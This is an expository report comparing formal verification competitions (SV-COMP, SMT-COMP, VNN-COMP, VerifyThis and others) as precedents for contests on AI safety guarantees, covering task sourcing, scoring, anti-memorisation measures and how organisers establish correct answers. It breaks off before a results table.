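# Formal verification competitions (SV-COMP, SMT-COMP, VerifyThis, VNN-COMP) as precedents for contests on AI safety guarantees

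## What verification contests are and how the main ones differ

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program, or some other precisely defined object, has a stated property. It aims to cover every possible input, whereas testing checks only some of them. These proofs are long and mostly mechanical, so researchers build tools that search for them, and for more than twenty years they have compared these tools in annual contests. The organisers collect problems, run every tool on them under the same limits, and rank the tools by their answers.

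SV-COMP, the Competition on Software Verification, is for tools that check programs in C and Java. SMT-COMP is for solvers of logical formulas, which many other verification tools use internally. VNN-COMP is for tools that check neural networks. In VerifyThis, people compete to prove small programs correct with tools of their choice. Anyone who wanted to score claims that an AI system is safe would have to determine which claims are true and decide how heavily to penalise false ones, two problems that the organisers of these contests have worked on for years.

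### A program, a formula and a network

Take a short function in C that returns a number without its minus sign:

```c
int magnitude(int x) {
    int r = x;
    if (x < 0) r = -x;
    assert(r >= 0);
    return r;
}
```

The assertion is a specification (or property), a precise statement of what the program must do. Here it requires that `r` is never negative at that line. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its specification, or to show that it does not. This program fails to meet its specification for one input. On an ordinary machine an `int` has 32 bits and runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart. The C standard leaves the result of negating it undefined, and in practice the result usually wraps round to the same negative number. The lowest value is therefore a counterexample, a concrete input that violates the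 specification. A tester who picks inputs at random has one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting it on each try. If the function's callers guarantee that `x` is above the lowest value, the assertion holds and a verifier can prove it.

In SV-COMP the specifications come from a fixed list. For C programs the 2026 list had six entries, which Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, their report on that edition, describe:

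- the program never reaches a given function (an assertion failure takes the form of a call to that function);
- it uses memory safely;
- it frees all its memory before it ends;
- its signed integers never overflow;
- it has no data races, in which two threads touch the same memory without coordination;
- it always terminates.

An SV-COMP task consists of a program, one property and the expected result (the answer recorded as correct). The function above would therefore make at least two tasks, one for the assertion and one for overflow.

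Many verifiers turn such a question into a formula. The way for `magnitude` to fail comes down to two lines that must both be true:

> x < 0
> −x < 0

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values make a formula like this true, returning "sat" (satisfiable) if some do and "unsat" if none can. The theories are the rules for whatever the variables stand for. If x is a mathematical integer, the formula is unsat, because the negative of a negative number is positive. If x is a 32-bit machine number, the formula is sat, with the solution x = −2,147,483,648. The formula describes a failure, so unsat means the failure cannot happen. A verifier that treated C's `int` as a mathematical integer would get unsat here and wrongly report that the function was correct.

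The third example is a neural network, a function whose numerical parameters come from training on data. A tiny one takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

> h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
> h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The network gives the label A if h₁ is larger and B otherwise. The max(0, ·) step is called a ReLU, and most networks in VNN-COMP contain it. For the input (0.6, 0.3) the two values are 0.9 and 0.3, so the label is A. A natural specification is that the label stays A when each input number changes by at most some small amount ε. Researchers call this local robustness, and it matters because changes to a picture that are too small for a person to see can change a classifier's answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give a typical local robustness task, which consists of one image, a value of ε,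 a time limit and a network that reads handwritten digits. The specification file describes a violation, as the formula above did, so unsat again means that the property holds.

### Soundness and completeness

The small network also shows why a tool may fail to answer. The check that takes the least computation works out the range of each quantity separately. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Then h₁ is at least 0.7 and h₂ at most 0.5, so the label is always A, which completes the proof.

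With ε = 0.2 the same method gives h₁ ≥ 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 0.7. These ranges overlap, so the method returns "unknown", even though the property holds because no single input reaches both bounds. Splitting the problem into two cases proves the property. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, h₁ − h₂ equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. Where x₁ < x₂, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at least 0.5. With ε = 0.4 the property fails, since the input (0.6, −0.1) gives h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.7, and therefore the label B.

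A tool is sound if its definite answers are always right, and complete if it reaches a definite answer on every task, given enough time. The range method is sound but incomplete. Adding case-splitting makes it complete for networks built from ReLUs, because n ReLUs produce at most 2ⁿ cases. But the number of cases can double with each ReLU, so the time needed can soon exceed any limit. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, combines far more refined versions of both steps. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain baseline that one of the organisers entered in 2026, came ninth of thirteen by searching for a counterexample, computing bounds and then stopping.

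Verifying programs is harder, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. No verifier for programs with unlimited memory can therefore be both sound and complete, so the field will always have some "unknown" results.

A tool can easily look stronger by giving up soundness. Suppose someone checks the small network by trying a hundred random inputs and declares the property proved if none changes the label. At ε = 0.301 the violating inputs fill about one part in 600 of the allowed region, so this procedure would wrongly declare a proof about 85% of the time. SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, searches much more cleverly, but it too infers unsat from the inputs it has tried. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound" in the entry that Ladner and colleagues reprint.

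A false "proved" does more damage than an "unknown" because it leads engineers to stop looking for violations. After an "unknown", they know as much as before and can keep testing, simplify the program or try another tool. A false claim of a violation is less dangerous than a false proof because it normally comes with a counterexample that anyone can run, while a bare "proved" can't be checked this way. Both false claims are soundness errors, meaning wrong definite answers, but the contests' rules and this report are mostly concerned with false proofs.

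Good tools therefore leave many tasks unanswered. SMT-COMP's *Equality_MachineArith (Single Query Track)* (2025) gives the results for a division of formulas that mix equality with machine arithmetic. The winning solver, cvc5, solved 5,168 of 8,931 tasks with no errors and left 3,763 open. SMT-COMP's ranking favours leaving a task open over answering it wrongly, because within a division a solver with fewer errors beats one with more correct answers.

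### Where the contests came from

The oldest contests in this family were for general logic. The CADE ATP System Competition (CASC) compares theorem provers, which search for proofs of statements in formal logic. The SAT competitions compare solvers for formulas whose variables can only be true or false. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) count three SAT competitions in the 1990s (1992, 1993 and 1996) and seventeen from 2002 onwards, plus a few smaller events under other names.

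SMT-COMP followed in 2005. *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library* (2026) dates the contest's use of SMT-LIB, the shared public collection of formulas, to that year. The current organisers still cite CASC and the SAT competitions as proof that public contests stimulate better tools (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, 2026). VerifyThis began in 2011 and has taken place every year since, except in 2020. SV-COMP began in 2012 and reached its fifteenth edition in 2026. VNN-COMP, the youngest, started in 2020, a year after a workshop that its organisers describe as its foundation.

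The later fields also built on the technology of the earlier ones. SMT solvers contain SAT solvers, and many software verifiers call SMT solvers. VNN-COMP states its specifications in VNN-LIB, whose first version was a subset of the SMT-LIB language. NeuralSAT, which came second in VNN-COMP 2025 and fourth in 2026, applies the search scheme of SMT solvers to neural networks.

Dozens of tool developers now plan their year around these contests. In October 2025, organisers and other interested researchers from fifteen contests, on subjects from planning to hardware checking, met at Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre. Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues report in *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning* that the participants found no universal method for running a fair contest and thought good practice depends on each community's goals and norms. The differences among the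 four contests support this view.

### The four contests side by side

| | SV-COMP | SMT-COMP | VNN-COMP | VerifyThis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A C or Java program and a property from a fixed list | A formula in the language of SMT-LIB | A trained network and a file that describes a violation | A problem in prose and pseudocode |
| What counts as an answer | "True" or "false", usually with a witness, a file that records why | "Sat" or "unsat"; some tracks also require supporting evidence | "Unsat" (the property holds), or "sat" with a counterexample | A formal specification, a program and a proof that the program meets it |
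| Who competes | Tools | Tools | Tools | People, with any tools, including AI |
| Who judges | Scripts compare answers with expected results; a jury of the chairs and tool teams helps to settle disputes | Scripts score the answers; the organisers decide disputes, without those who have a stake | Scripts score the answers; if tools disagree, a valid counterexample decides | The organisers assess correctness, completeness and elegance |
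| Latest edition | 2026: 36,402 C tasks and 1,731 Java tasks | 2026: five tracks, with 519 tasks in one logic of the main track | 2026: 3,618 tasks in 24 regular and 6 extended task sets | 2026: 24 teams |

In the three contests for tools, a tool may also answer "unknown", which earns no points. In the VerifyThis column, "completeness" refers to a team's solution, not to the completeness of a tool.

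The contests' sizes are hard to compare, because a task can take a fraction of a second or run until its time limit. SV-COMP 2026 was the largest edition so far, with 61 verifiers for C and 11 for Java, and more C tasks than the 33,353 of the year before. VNN-COMP is growing faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an edition with eight teams and 25 sets of related tasks, 16 regular and 9 extended. A year later, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. A task set is regular if at least half of the participating tool teams voted for it. The networks in the regular sets include small ones for detecting aircraft collisions, with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each, and an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

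SMT-COMP divides its formulas by logic, meaning the theories they involve, so its size depends on which logics attract competitors. The figure of 519 is for formulas in linear arithmetic over the real numbers, and comes from *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026), a paper on a new solver for that logic. In the main track, solvers answer one query per formula. Other tracks are for solvers that answer a series of queries, produce satisfying values, identify a contradictory part of an unsatisfiable formula, or use many processors at once. The count of VerifyThis teams comes from LMF (2026), a French laboratory whose members won the main prize in Turin.

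### What the organisers want

Beyer and Strejček give seven objectives for SV-COMP. The first is to survey the state of the art and make new verifiers visible. The second and third are to maintain a free public collection of tasks and to set common standards for stating properties and reporting results, so that tools can be compared. The fourth is to help industry adopt new techniques sooner by showing what each verifier is good at. The 2020 report added two more objectives, teaching doctoral students and others how to run reproducible experiments and giving teams with little computing power results on large task sets. The last is to preserve the tools in a standard form for reuse. In *SV-COMP 2025*, their slides for the previous edition, Beyer and Strejček (2025) put the motive more bluntly, writing that the field suffers from results that others cannot reproduce.

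SMT-COMP's rules set a narrower aim, to spur advances in solvers on formulas "of practical interest". Winterer and colleagues encourage researchers to submit new formulas as well as new solvers. The organisers of VNN-COMP want to make existing approaches comparable, bring their developers together and help shape the field's direction. According to its 2026 call for participation, VerifyThis aims to give people interested in verification a hands-on and enjoyable occasion for discussion, and to evaluate "the usability of program verification techniques and tools". The second aim explains why the contestants are people, since a tool's usability can be evaluated only when somebody uses it.

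Certifying a product is not among the listed aims of any of these competitions. SV-COMP ranks verifiers, and the programs in its task set serve to compare them. For that purpose, a program with well-known faults is as useful as an unexamined one, and often more useful, because the organisers know the correct answer and can spot wrong ones.

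## Where the tasks come from and how they are chosen

SV-COMP runs each verifier on every relevant task in a shared repository. SMT-COMP draws a random sample from a much larger library. VNN-COMP collects task proposals each year, and the entrants vote on which belong in the regular track. All three tool contests depend on volunteers for their tasks, and many of those volunteers also develop the tools.

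### SV-COMP's open repository

SV-COMP keeps its programs in SV-Benchmarks, a public repository that anyone can add to. According to *Benchmark Verification Tasks*, a page on the SV-COMP website, participants also send in corrections, and the repository keeps a public record of every change. Test-Comp, a sister contest for tools that generate test inputs, uses the same collection. In *Evaluating Tools for Automatic Software Testing (Report on Test-Comp 2026)*, Beyer (2026) counts 16,217 test-generation tasks in the collection.

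Beyer and Strejček describe the training phase that begins each edition of SV-COMP. Teams submit new versions of their tools as often as they like, the organisers run them on the relevant tasks, and everyone sees the results. A team that gets an unexpected answer can repair its tool or report that the task is faulty. About two weeks before the phase ends, the organisers freeze the task set. They then run the final versions, and teams may still challenge a task. If a challenge leads to a change, the organisers mark the task as void and leave it out of the scores, so a team can't gain points from a late correction.

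Under this arrangement, competitors check the task set for errors, since some of them lose points when an expected result is wrong. But developers have also studied the tasks, and their tools' results on them, before the final run.

### How SMT-COMP samples its library

SMT-LIB holds far more formulas than SMT-COMP could run. The 2025 edition took 9.98 years of processor time, which left the organisers little time to correct errors or check results before announcing them. Winterer and colleagues therefore reduced the number of tasks for 2026.

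SMT-COMP's organisers may first drop formulas they consider inappropriate and trim families that would otherwise dominate. A family is a group of related formulas, usually from one application or generating tool. The organisers prefer formulas with a use outside SMT research. In the main track, they then remove every task that all solvers answered in under a second in the contests from 2018 to 2024.

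The size of the sample depends on n, the number of tasks in a logic:

| Tasks in the logic (n) | Tasks selected |
|---|---|
| up to 300 | all |
| 301 to 600 | 300 |
| 601 to 1,000 | half of them |
| over 1,000 | 500 + (n − 1,000)/10 |

For a logic with 5,000 tasks, the last line gives 500 + 4,000/10 = 900, or 18%. A logic with 100,000 tasks would contribute 10,400, about a tenth. The 2026 contest used 519 tasks in linear real arithmetic, which is the formula's result for a pool of about 1,190. In logics with more than 600 tasks, the organisers first pick one task at random from each new family, so that every new family is represented, and then fill the remaining places at random.

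Removing easy tasks saves computing time and makes it easier to tell good solvers apart. It also means that a solver that answers 60% of the contest's tasks would answer a larger share of the full library, which includes the formulas that every solver solves quickly. The rule removes a task only if every solver was fast on it, so one slow entrant is enough to keep an easy formula in the contest.

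The organisers of a contest for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle weighted sums of true/false variables, chose to keep some easy tasks. *Benchmarks selection*, a page from the French computer science laboratory CRIL, classifies 7,430 of the 20,906 tasks (35.5%) in one of the contest's tracks as easy. The steering committee considered limits on easy tasks between 10% and 20% of the selection, failed to agree unanimously, and settled on 20%.

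### Proposals and votes in VNN-COMP

Neural network verification has no library as old or as large as SMT-LIB, so VNN-COMP invites anyone to propose task sets. Proposers from outside the tool teams have included Collins Aerospace, with networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last, and a group from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, with networks that predict settings for a power grid.

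A proposer chooses a time limit for each task, and the limits in one set may total at most six hours. Ladner and colleagues give six one-hour tasks and 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes as examples. The cap affects what a set can test. When researchers first tried to verify the 186 tasks in the aircraft-collision set, ACAS Xu, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Each task now has a limit of 116 seconds so that the set fits within six hours. The organisers do not apply the cap to every set. In the 2026 statistics, the power-grid set has a total of 11.5 hours and a set about an aircraft taxiing controller has 15 hours.

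Entrants then vote on the proposed sets, and VNN-COMP (2025) asked for one vote per tool team. Sets chosen by at least half of the teams enter the regular track, and the rest enter the extended track if at least one team chose them. In both 2025 and 2026 every proposed set received at least one vote, so the organisers scored them all. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of 8 May for proposals, 29 May for votes and 30 June for final tool scripts. Entrants thus had about a month after the vote to adapt their tools to sets whose networks they could already inspect.

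Members of competing teams also proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular sets in 2026, according to the proposers' descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reprint. Seven of these came from the team behind α,β-CROWN, which won. A team that builds a set knows it earlier and better than anyone else, but that doesn't prove that the sets favour their authors. Experts in a field are also the people most likely to know which problems are hard.

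For three of its sets, the α,β-CROWN team removed tasks that CROWN, an early and simple version of its method, could already prove. This makes the sets harder, but it also removes points that simpler tools built on the same method would have earned.

### Defences against memorising

Since the tasks are public, a tool could in principle recognise a file and print a stored answer. SMT-COMP has the most elaborate precautions against this. Before the contest, a program called a scrambler alters each formula slightly and strips out its annotations, which in SMT-LIB files can include the expected answer. Consider the two lines that described a failure of the function `magnitude`:

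> x < 0
> −x < 0

Renaming x to v and swapping the lines would change the file's text but not the question, so a tool that matched the text against a stored copy would fail to recognize the question. Winterer and colleagues consider it cheating to rely on any identifying features, such as variable names and line order.

The scrambler and the sampling both use random numbers, so whoever chose the seed (the number that determines all the others) could influence which tasks appear. Each entrant therefore submits an integer with its solver, and the organisers add these up, modulo 2³⁰. They then add 100 times the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index on a trading day fixed by the timetable, dropping any remaining decimals. If the index opened at 23,456.78, they would add 2,345,678. The organisers include no number of their own and do not control share prices, so they can't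 pick a seed that suits a particular solver.

In 2026 SMT-COMP also began to draw its tasks from the previous year's release of the library. The tasks are still public. Winterer and colleagues consider this fairer because all participants have had the same chance to see the formulas, whereas someone who had just contributed a family to a fresh release would know it better than the others. The drawback is that new formulas have to wait a year before they can influence the contest.

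VNN-COMP uses seeds to create new tasks, and its organisers tell proposers on the competition website to include a way of doing this. For example, the set from Collins Aerospace comes with a script that picks random points from test data and builds properties around them. Kaulen and colleagues report that participants chose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public. However, the seed changes the properties but not the networks, so a team can still adjust its tool to the networks. Some sets, such as ACAS Xu with its ten fixed properties and 45 fixed networks, don't change at all.

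SV-COMP's training phase lets teams work on the tasks that will be scored, so there is no secret sample and there are no new tasks at the end. In many categories, a verifier that had only stored the answers would still face an obstacle, because it must also produce a witness, a justification that another tool can check.

### What the specification language allows

A contest's tasks can only test properties that its specification language can express. SV-COMP has a fixed list of properties, which includes nothing like "this function sorts its input". To test that, a task's author has to write the condition into the program, so that the program calls a forbidden function when the condition is violated.

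VNN-COMP splits each task between two files. The network is in ONNX, a standard format for trained models, and the specification is in VNN-LIB. In the first version of VNN-LIB, variables beginning with X stand for the network's inputs and variables beginning with Y for its outputs. For the tiny network in the previous section, with input (0.6, 0.3) and ε = 0.1, the assertions would look like this:

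```
(assert (>= X_0 0.5))
(assert (<= X_0 0.7))
(assert (>= X_1 0.2))
(assert (<= X_1 0.4))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

The first four lines describe the allowed inputs. The last line describes a violation, in which the output for label A is no larger than the output for label B.

Some proposers wanted to check properties that they could not express in VNN-LIB, so they built part of each property into the network. The specification for the taxiing controller compares the output with a linear function of the input, so its proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output side and a further layer that calculates the comparison. The physical constraints in the power-grid set involve sines and cosines, so its proposers attached a second component to the network that computes how badly a prediction violates each constraint. The specification then only has to limit the size of each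 violation.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies four faults in the first version of the language. One is that proposers with a question about two networks, or about two runs of one network, had to work around the language by merging the networks into a single file. A solver then couldn't reuse what it had learned about one copy for the other, and the file it verified was not the one engineers would deploy. The first version also lacked a formal syntax, which had led solvers to accept incompatible variants of the language, and it lacked number types and a precise mathematical meaning for queries.

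Version 2.0 came out in December 2025. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, lists support for several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs, and conditions on a network's hidden layers. The question whether raising x₁ can ever lower h₁ in the tiny network now takes a few lines (the line that gives the language version is left out here):

```
(declare-network f
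  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1,2])
  (declare-output W real [1,2]))
(assert (>= V[0,0] X[0,0]))
(assert (== V[0,1] X[0,1]))
(assert (< W[0,0] Y[0,0]))
```

Here g is a second copy of f. The assertions require g's first input to be at least as large as f's, their second inputs to be equal, and g's first output to be smaller than f's. Since h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) never decreases as x₁ increases, the query is unsat and the property holds. Because g is declared `equal-to` f, the solver can transfer deductions from one copy to the other. A related phrase, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same structure but different parameters, such as a model before and after retraining.

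The word `real` deals with the missing number types. Computers run networks with rounded floating-point numbers, while many verifiers reason as if the numbers were exact. Treating C's `int` as a mathematical integer creates the same kind of mismatch. Anyone who writes `real` in a query explicitly allows exact-number reasoning and accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as it runs. ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no precise mathematical definition of what a model computes, so Roy and colleagues defined VNN-LIB relative to a short list of things that any model format must supply.

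In 2026 every regular set came in both versions of the language. Four sets in the extended track used features that exist only in version 2.0, including one for checking whether collision-avoidance networks respond monotonically to their inputs. Most tools handled the new format and fell back to the old one when they met a construct they did not support. Ladner and colleagues want to use only the new version next year. Some workarounds will remain even then, because Roy and colleagues' published grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine.

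Software verification has the same difficulty in its input languages. The C standard leaves some results undefined, as in `magnitude`, and the size of a number or a pointer can depend on the machine, so SV-COMP states for each task whether it assumes a 32-bit or a 64-bit architecture. Beyer and Strejček write that clear formal semantics are "painfully missing" for C and Java. Researchers therefore created SV-LIB, a language with precise semantics for programs, specifications and witnesses. The 2026 contest included 254 SV-LIB tasks as a trial, with three verifiers and one validator. But industry writes its programs in C and Java, and a proof about an SV-LIB translation applies to the original program only if the translation is correct.

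### Do the tasks represent real use?

One could object that researchers supply tasks that suit research, so that a high score says little about practical value. The networks in VNN-COMP give this objection some force. These four sets come from the 2025 edition, with the sizes that Kaulen and colleagues list:

| Task set | Parameters | Numbers in the input | What each task asks |
|---|---|---|---|
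| safeNLP | about 4,000 | 30 | Does a classifier keep its label for everything in a box around a sentence and its rewordings? |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 5 | Does a collision-avoidance network give acceptable turn advice throughout a range of situations? |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Does the label of a small picture survive a tiny change to every input number? |
| VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | Does the label of a photograph survive a change to selected pixels, from one pixel to all of them? |

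The vision transformers are small versions of a design common in current AI. Full-sized ones were too hard to verify, so the proposers reduced them to two and three layers with three attention heads each and replaced one of the standard components. The two networks label about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Each task allows every input number to change by up to 1/255, which is one step on the brightness scale that image files use. The proposers discarded pictures for which a strong search found a counterexample and pictures whose tasks a simple method could already prove.

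VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger, but some of its tasks are modest because they change only a single pixel. Nearly all of the input stays fixed, so a verifier has far fewer possibilities to cover than the network's size suggests. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty for other reasons too. One set in the contest includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, but many of those parameters are zero and the networks have only two inputs. VGG16 and the vision transformers were in the extended track in 2025 and moved to the regular track in 2026.

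The safeNLP set comes closest to the concerns people have about chatbots. It covers users asking whether they are talking to a machine and users asking for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with one hidden layer classifies the list. The proposers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contains them all. Verification covers only the small network on that box, so the guarantee excludes the language model and any rewording that lands outside the box.

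In other sets, proposers simplified a system to fit the tools. One group replaced a tree of networks with a single larger network because verifiers could not handle the step that selects a branch. Another kept the output format of the object detector YOLO but replaced its main part with a much smaller network.

The organisers know about the problem, and SV-COMP has made the most direct attempt to solve it. Its SoftwareSystems category contains code from device drivers, the BusyBox utilities and an Amazon library. In 2025 it gained 146 tasks from the Intel TDX module, software that isolates virtual machines from the computer on which they run, and in 2026 there were 836. The code needed a way to state that a whole block of memory may hold arbitrary values, which the contest's conventions lacked, so the organisers introduced a new function for it. All 836 tasks come from one piece of software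 and make up about 2% of the C tasks, so they add realism more than variety. The number of Java tasks grew from 1,345 to 1,731, partly through ARG-V, a tool that turns projects on GitHub into verification tasks.

Huawei sponsored an SV-COMP category in 2026. The organizers announced a set of concurrency problems, some contributed by the company and others taken from the existing collection, with prizes of €3,000, €1,500 and €500 for tools without Huawei employees on the team. Huawei is paying for answers and so presumably cares about them, which is better evidence of practical relevance than a researcher's guess. So far, though, this is one sponsor and a trial category.

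Relusplitter deals with a different weakness, which is that old tasks become too easy. Verifiers have the least trouble with a ReLU if its input stays on one side of zero throughout the allowed region, because it then needs no case split. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool rewrites a network so that such ReLUs become undecided while the network computes the same function. In the tiny network with ε = 0.1, the quantity z = x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, so the ReLU in h₁ = max(0, z) is settled from the start. One can rewrite z as

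> 0.9 + max(0, z − 0.9) − max(0, 0.9 − z)

The value is the same for every z, but the expression contains two ReLUs that can each be active or inactive. The 2026 set built with Relusplitter had 120 tasks, made up of selected tasks from four older sets and harder versions of them. This method produces new tasks without training a new network, but it does not make them more realistic, since an engineer would have no reason to deploy the rewritten version.

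## How organisers know the right answer

A harder task is useful in a contest only if the organisers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Relusplitter makes this easy because a rewritten network computes the same function as the original and so has the same answer. Most hard tasks have no such original, and the tasks that best separate strong tools from ordinary ones are often those nobody has solved. Organisers therefore record answers in advance, compare the tools' answers with one another, run the counterexamples that tools submit, or choose an answer first and build a task to match it.

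### Answers recorded in advance

SV-COMP keeps a small definition file beside each program, with the property and the expected result. For the function `magnitude` and the overflow property, it would look like this:

```yaml
format_version: '2.0'
input_files: 'magnitude.c'
properties:
  - property_file: ../properties/no-overflow.prp
    expected_verdict: false
options:
  language: C
  data_model: ILP32
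```

`ILP32` stands for a machine on which `int`, `long` and pointers all have 32 bits. `false` means that the program violates the property. To score a verifier, a script compares the verifier's answer with that word.

The contributor of a task proposes its expected result, "true" or "false". A counterexample is enough to justify "false", but for "true" the contributor has to rely on an argument, on how they built the program, or on what an earlier verifier reported.

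The expected result also depends on how the program is interpreted, so two people can disagree about it without either making a mistake in logic. Someone who goes by what ordinary machines do would record "false" for the assertion in `magnitude` as well. A strict reader could object that the C standard does not define the program's behaviour for the lowest input.

The organisers have too many C tasks to recheck every expected result by hand, so they rely on the teams to challenge wrong ones. When a late challenge succeeds, the task becomes void, and a tool that answered correctly avoids the penalty but gets no points.

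Nobody complains about a wrong label that doesn't lower any tool's score. If every verifier runs out of time on a task, or makes the same mistake as the person who labelled it, the error stays in the collection. Such errors should therefore last longest on tasks that few tools can solve.

### Agreement between solvers

Formulas in SMT-LIB also have a recorded status of sat, unsat or unknown. If the status is known, SMT-COMP counts a contrary answer as an error. If it is unknown, Winterer and colleagues count any definite answer as correct, with one exception. In the main track, the organisers remove a formula of unknown status before computing the scores if two solvers contradict each other on it and neither made an error on the division's formulas of known status.

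Suppose that solvers A and B have made no errors on formulas of known status, and that solver C has made one. For a formula of unknown status, the rule works out like this:

| A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | no answer | no answer | A's answer counts as correct |
| sat | sat | unsat | All three answers count as correct |
| sat | unsat | unsat | The organisers remove the formula |

The second row looks odd, since sat and unsat can't both be right, but it does little harm to the ranking because C's earlier error already places it behind A and B in the division. The first row matters more because it contains the most impressive kind of result, an answer that only one solver can produce, and nobody has checked it.

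If B is wrong in the third row, A gets no credit for its correct answer and B is not penalised on this formula. The organisers do publish such disagreements for information, so B's developers can look for the bug.

An unchallenged error in the main track can also affect scoring in the track for finding contradictory parts of formulas. That track may include formulas of unknown status if a solver without known errors reported them unsat in the main track. If that report was wrong, a solver that correctly answers sat receives an error.

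Voting among solvers cannot settle the right answer when the votes are tied. CHC-COMP is a contest for solvers of constrained Horn clauses, a rule-like form of logic into which many verifiers translate programs with loops. Eight solvers took part in 2026, and the organisers ran a ninth outside the competition. Bajzi and Britikov (2026) reported around 20 tasks on which equal numbers of solvers answered sat and unsat, and they posted these as an open issue for the community. They also ignored last-minute changes to the tasks when computing scores, much as SV-COMP ignores void tasks.

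### Trusted values in the Model Checking Contest

The Model Checking Contest (2026) has the most elaborate system for working out answers from agreement between tools. The tools analyse models of concurrent systems, written as Petri nets, in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Every year the organisers generate new formulas about these models and publish them only after all the tools have been submitted. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports 218,736 new formulas for that year. Because the formulas are new, the answers cannot be memorised or recorded beforehand.

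The organisers begin by measuring how reliable each tool is. They collect all the values on which a majority of the tools agree, with at least three tools behind each value. A tool's confidence is the share of its own answers within this collection that match the agreed value:

> confidence = matching answers ÷ answers given within the collection

They then go through every value again and decide which one to trust:

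- If all the tools that answered agree, their answer is the trusted value.
- If they disagree, each tool's vote counts in proportion to its confidence, and the weighted majority wins.
- If only two tools answered and they differ, the tool with the higher confidence wins. With equal confidence, the value stays unknown.
- If only one tool answered, the organisers accept the answer if the tool's confidence is at least 0.997. Otherwise the value stays unknown.

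In 2026 Tapaal, a tool from Aalborg University, matched all 182,819 of its values in the collection. ITS-Tools, from Sorbonne University, missed three out of 183,862. Two newcomers also did well but missed a larger share. TY, whose developer built it with generative AI, missed 147 of 45,041, and petrivet, from the Technical University of Munich, missed 46 of 1,867.

The weights have little influence when confidence values are so close to one. TY's vote weighs 0.997 and petrivet's 0.975, so if both newcomers gave the same wrong answer, they would outvote Tapaal by almost two to one. When only two tools answer and they disagree, however, the smallest difference in confidence decides. If only Tapaal and ITS-Tools had answered, overall confidence would settle any dispute in Tapaal's favour, because of three values out of more than 180,000.

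The rule for lone answers matters most in practice. Tapaal gave 18,002 answers that no other competing tool could produce, about 9% of its correct values. For CTL formulas, which describe how a system's possible futures branch, the share was 30%. The organisers accepted these answers based on Tapaal's record. Kordon and colleagues give the threshold as 99.997%, which is stricter than the 99.7% in the rules, but if tools are judged by their overall confidence, both thresholds exclude only the two newcomers.

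A tool's good record is some evidence that its answers are right, but the organisers measure it on values that at least three tools could compute, which tend to be the easier ones. A bug in the part of Tapaal that handles the hardest formulas would leave its confidence at 100%.

Some of the agreement may also be between tools and their own earlier versions. Only three tools competed in the CTL category, and one of them, TY, answered just 13,463 of the values used to measure confidence there. Yet the organisers measured Tapaal on 32,137. Three-way agreement on the rest seems possible only if they also counted a reference entry they had assembled from the 2025 winners, which included earlier versions of this year's tools.

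### Running the counterexamples

When one tool in VNN-COMP claims a proof and another claims a violation, the organisers decide by evidence rather than by vote. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tool that claims the violation is correct if it supplies a valid counterexample and wrong if it doesn't. To check a counterexample, the organisers take the input from the submitted file and compute the network's output themselves with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running trained models. They ignore the output that the tool reported because some tools left it out or gave one that differed.

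A real counterexample from one tool refutes false proofs from any number of others, and checking it takes a single run of the network, however long the search took. But a false proof stands unless a rival tool finds a counterexample.

Even the single run proved unreliable in some cases. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants in November, four months after the organisers presented the results, that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one kind of hardware but caused no violation on another. The organisers had not seen this in earlier editions.

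The cause was rounding. Networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so the order of additions can change a sum:

> (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
> (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000 before it subtracts. A graphics processor divides long sums among many small units and may add the terms in a different order from an ordinary processor. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but a counterexample can depend on a difference just as small. Suppose some input to the tiny network from the first section makes h₁ smaller than h₂ by 0.0000002 on the verifier's machine and larger by the same amount on the organisers' machine. The label is then B on one machine and A on the other.

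The organisers therefore computed the results twice. With zero tolerance, a counterexample had to violate the specification exactly when they ran it on their own machine. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, they also accepted an input that missed a violation by no more than a millionth. These are the regular-track results for the top six tools:

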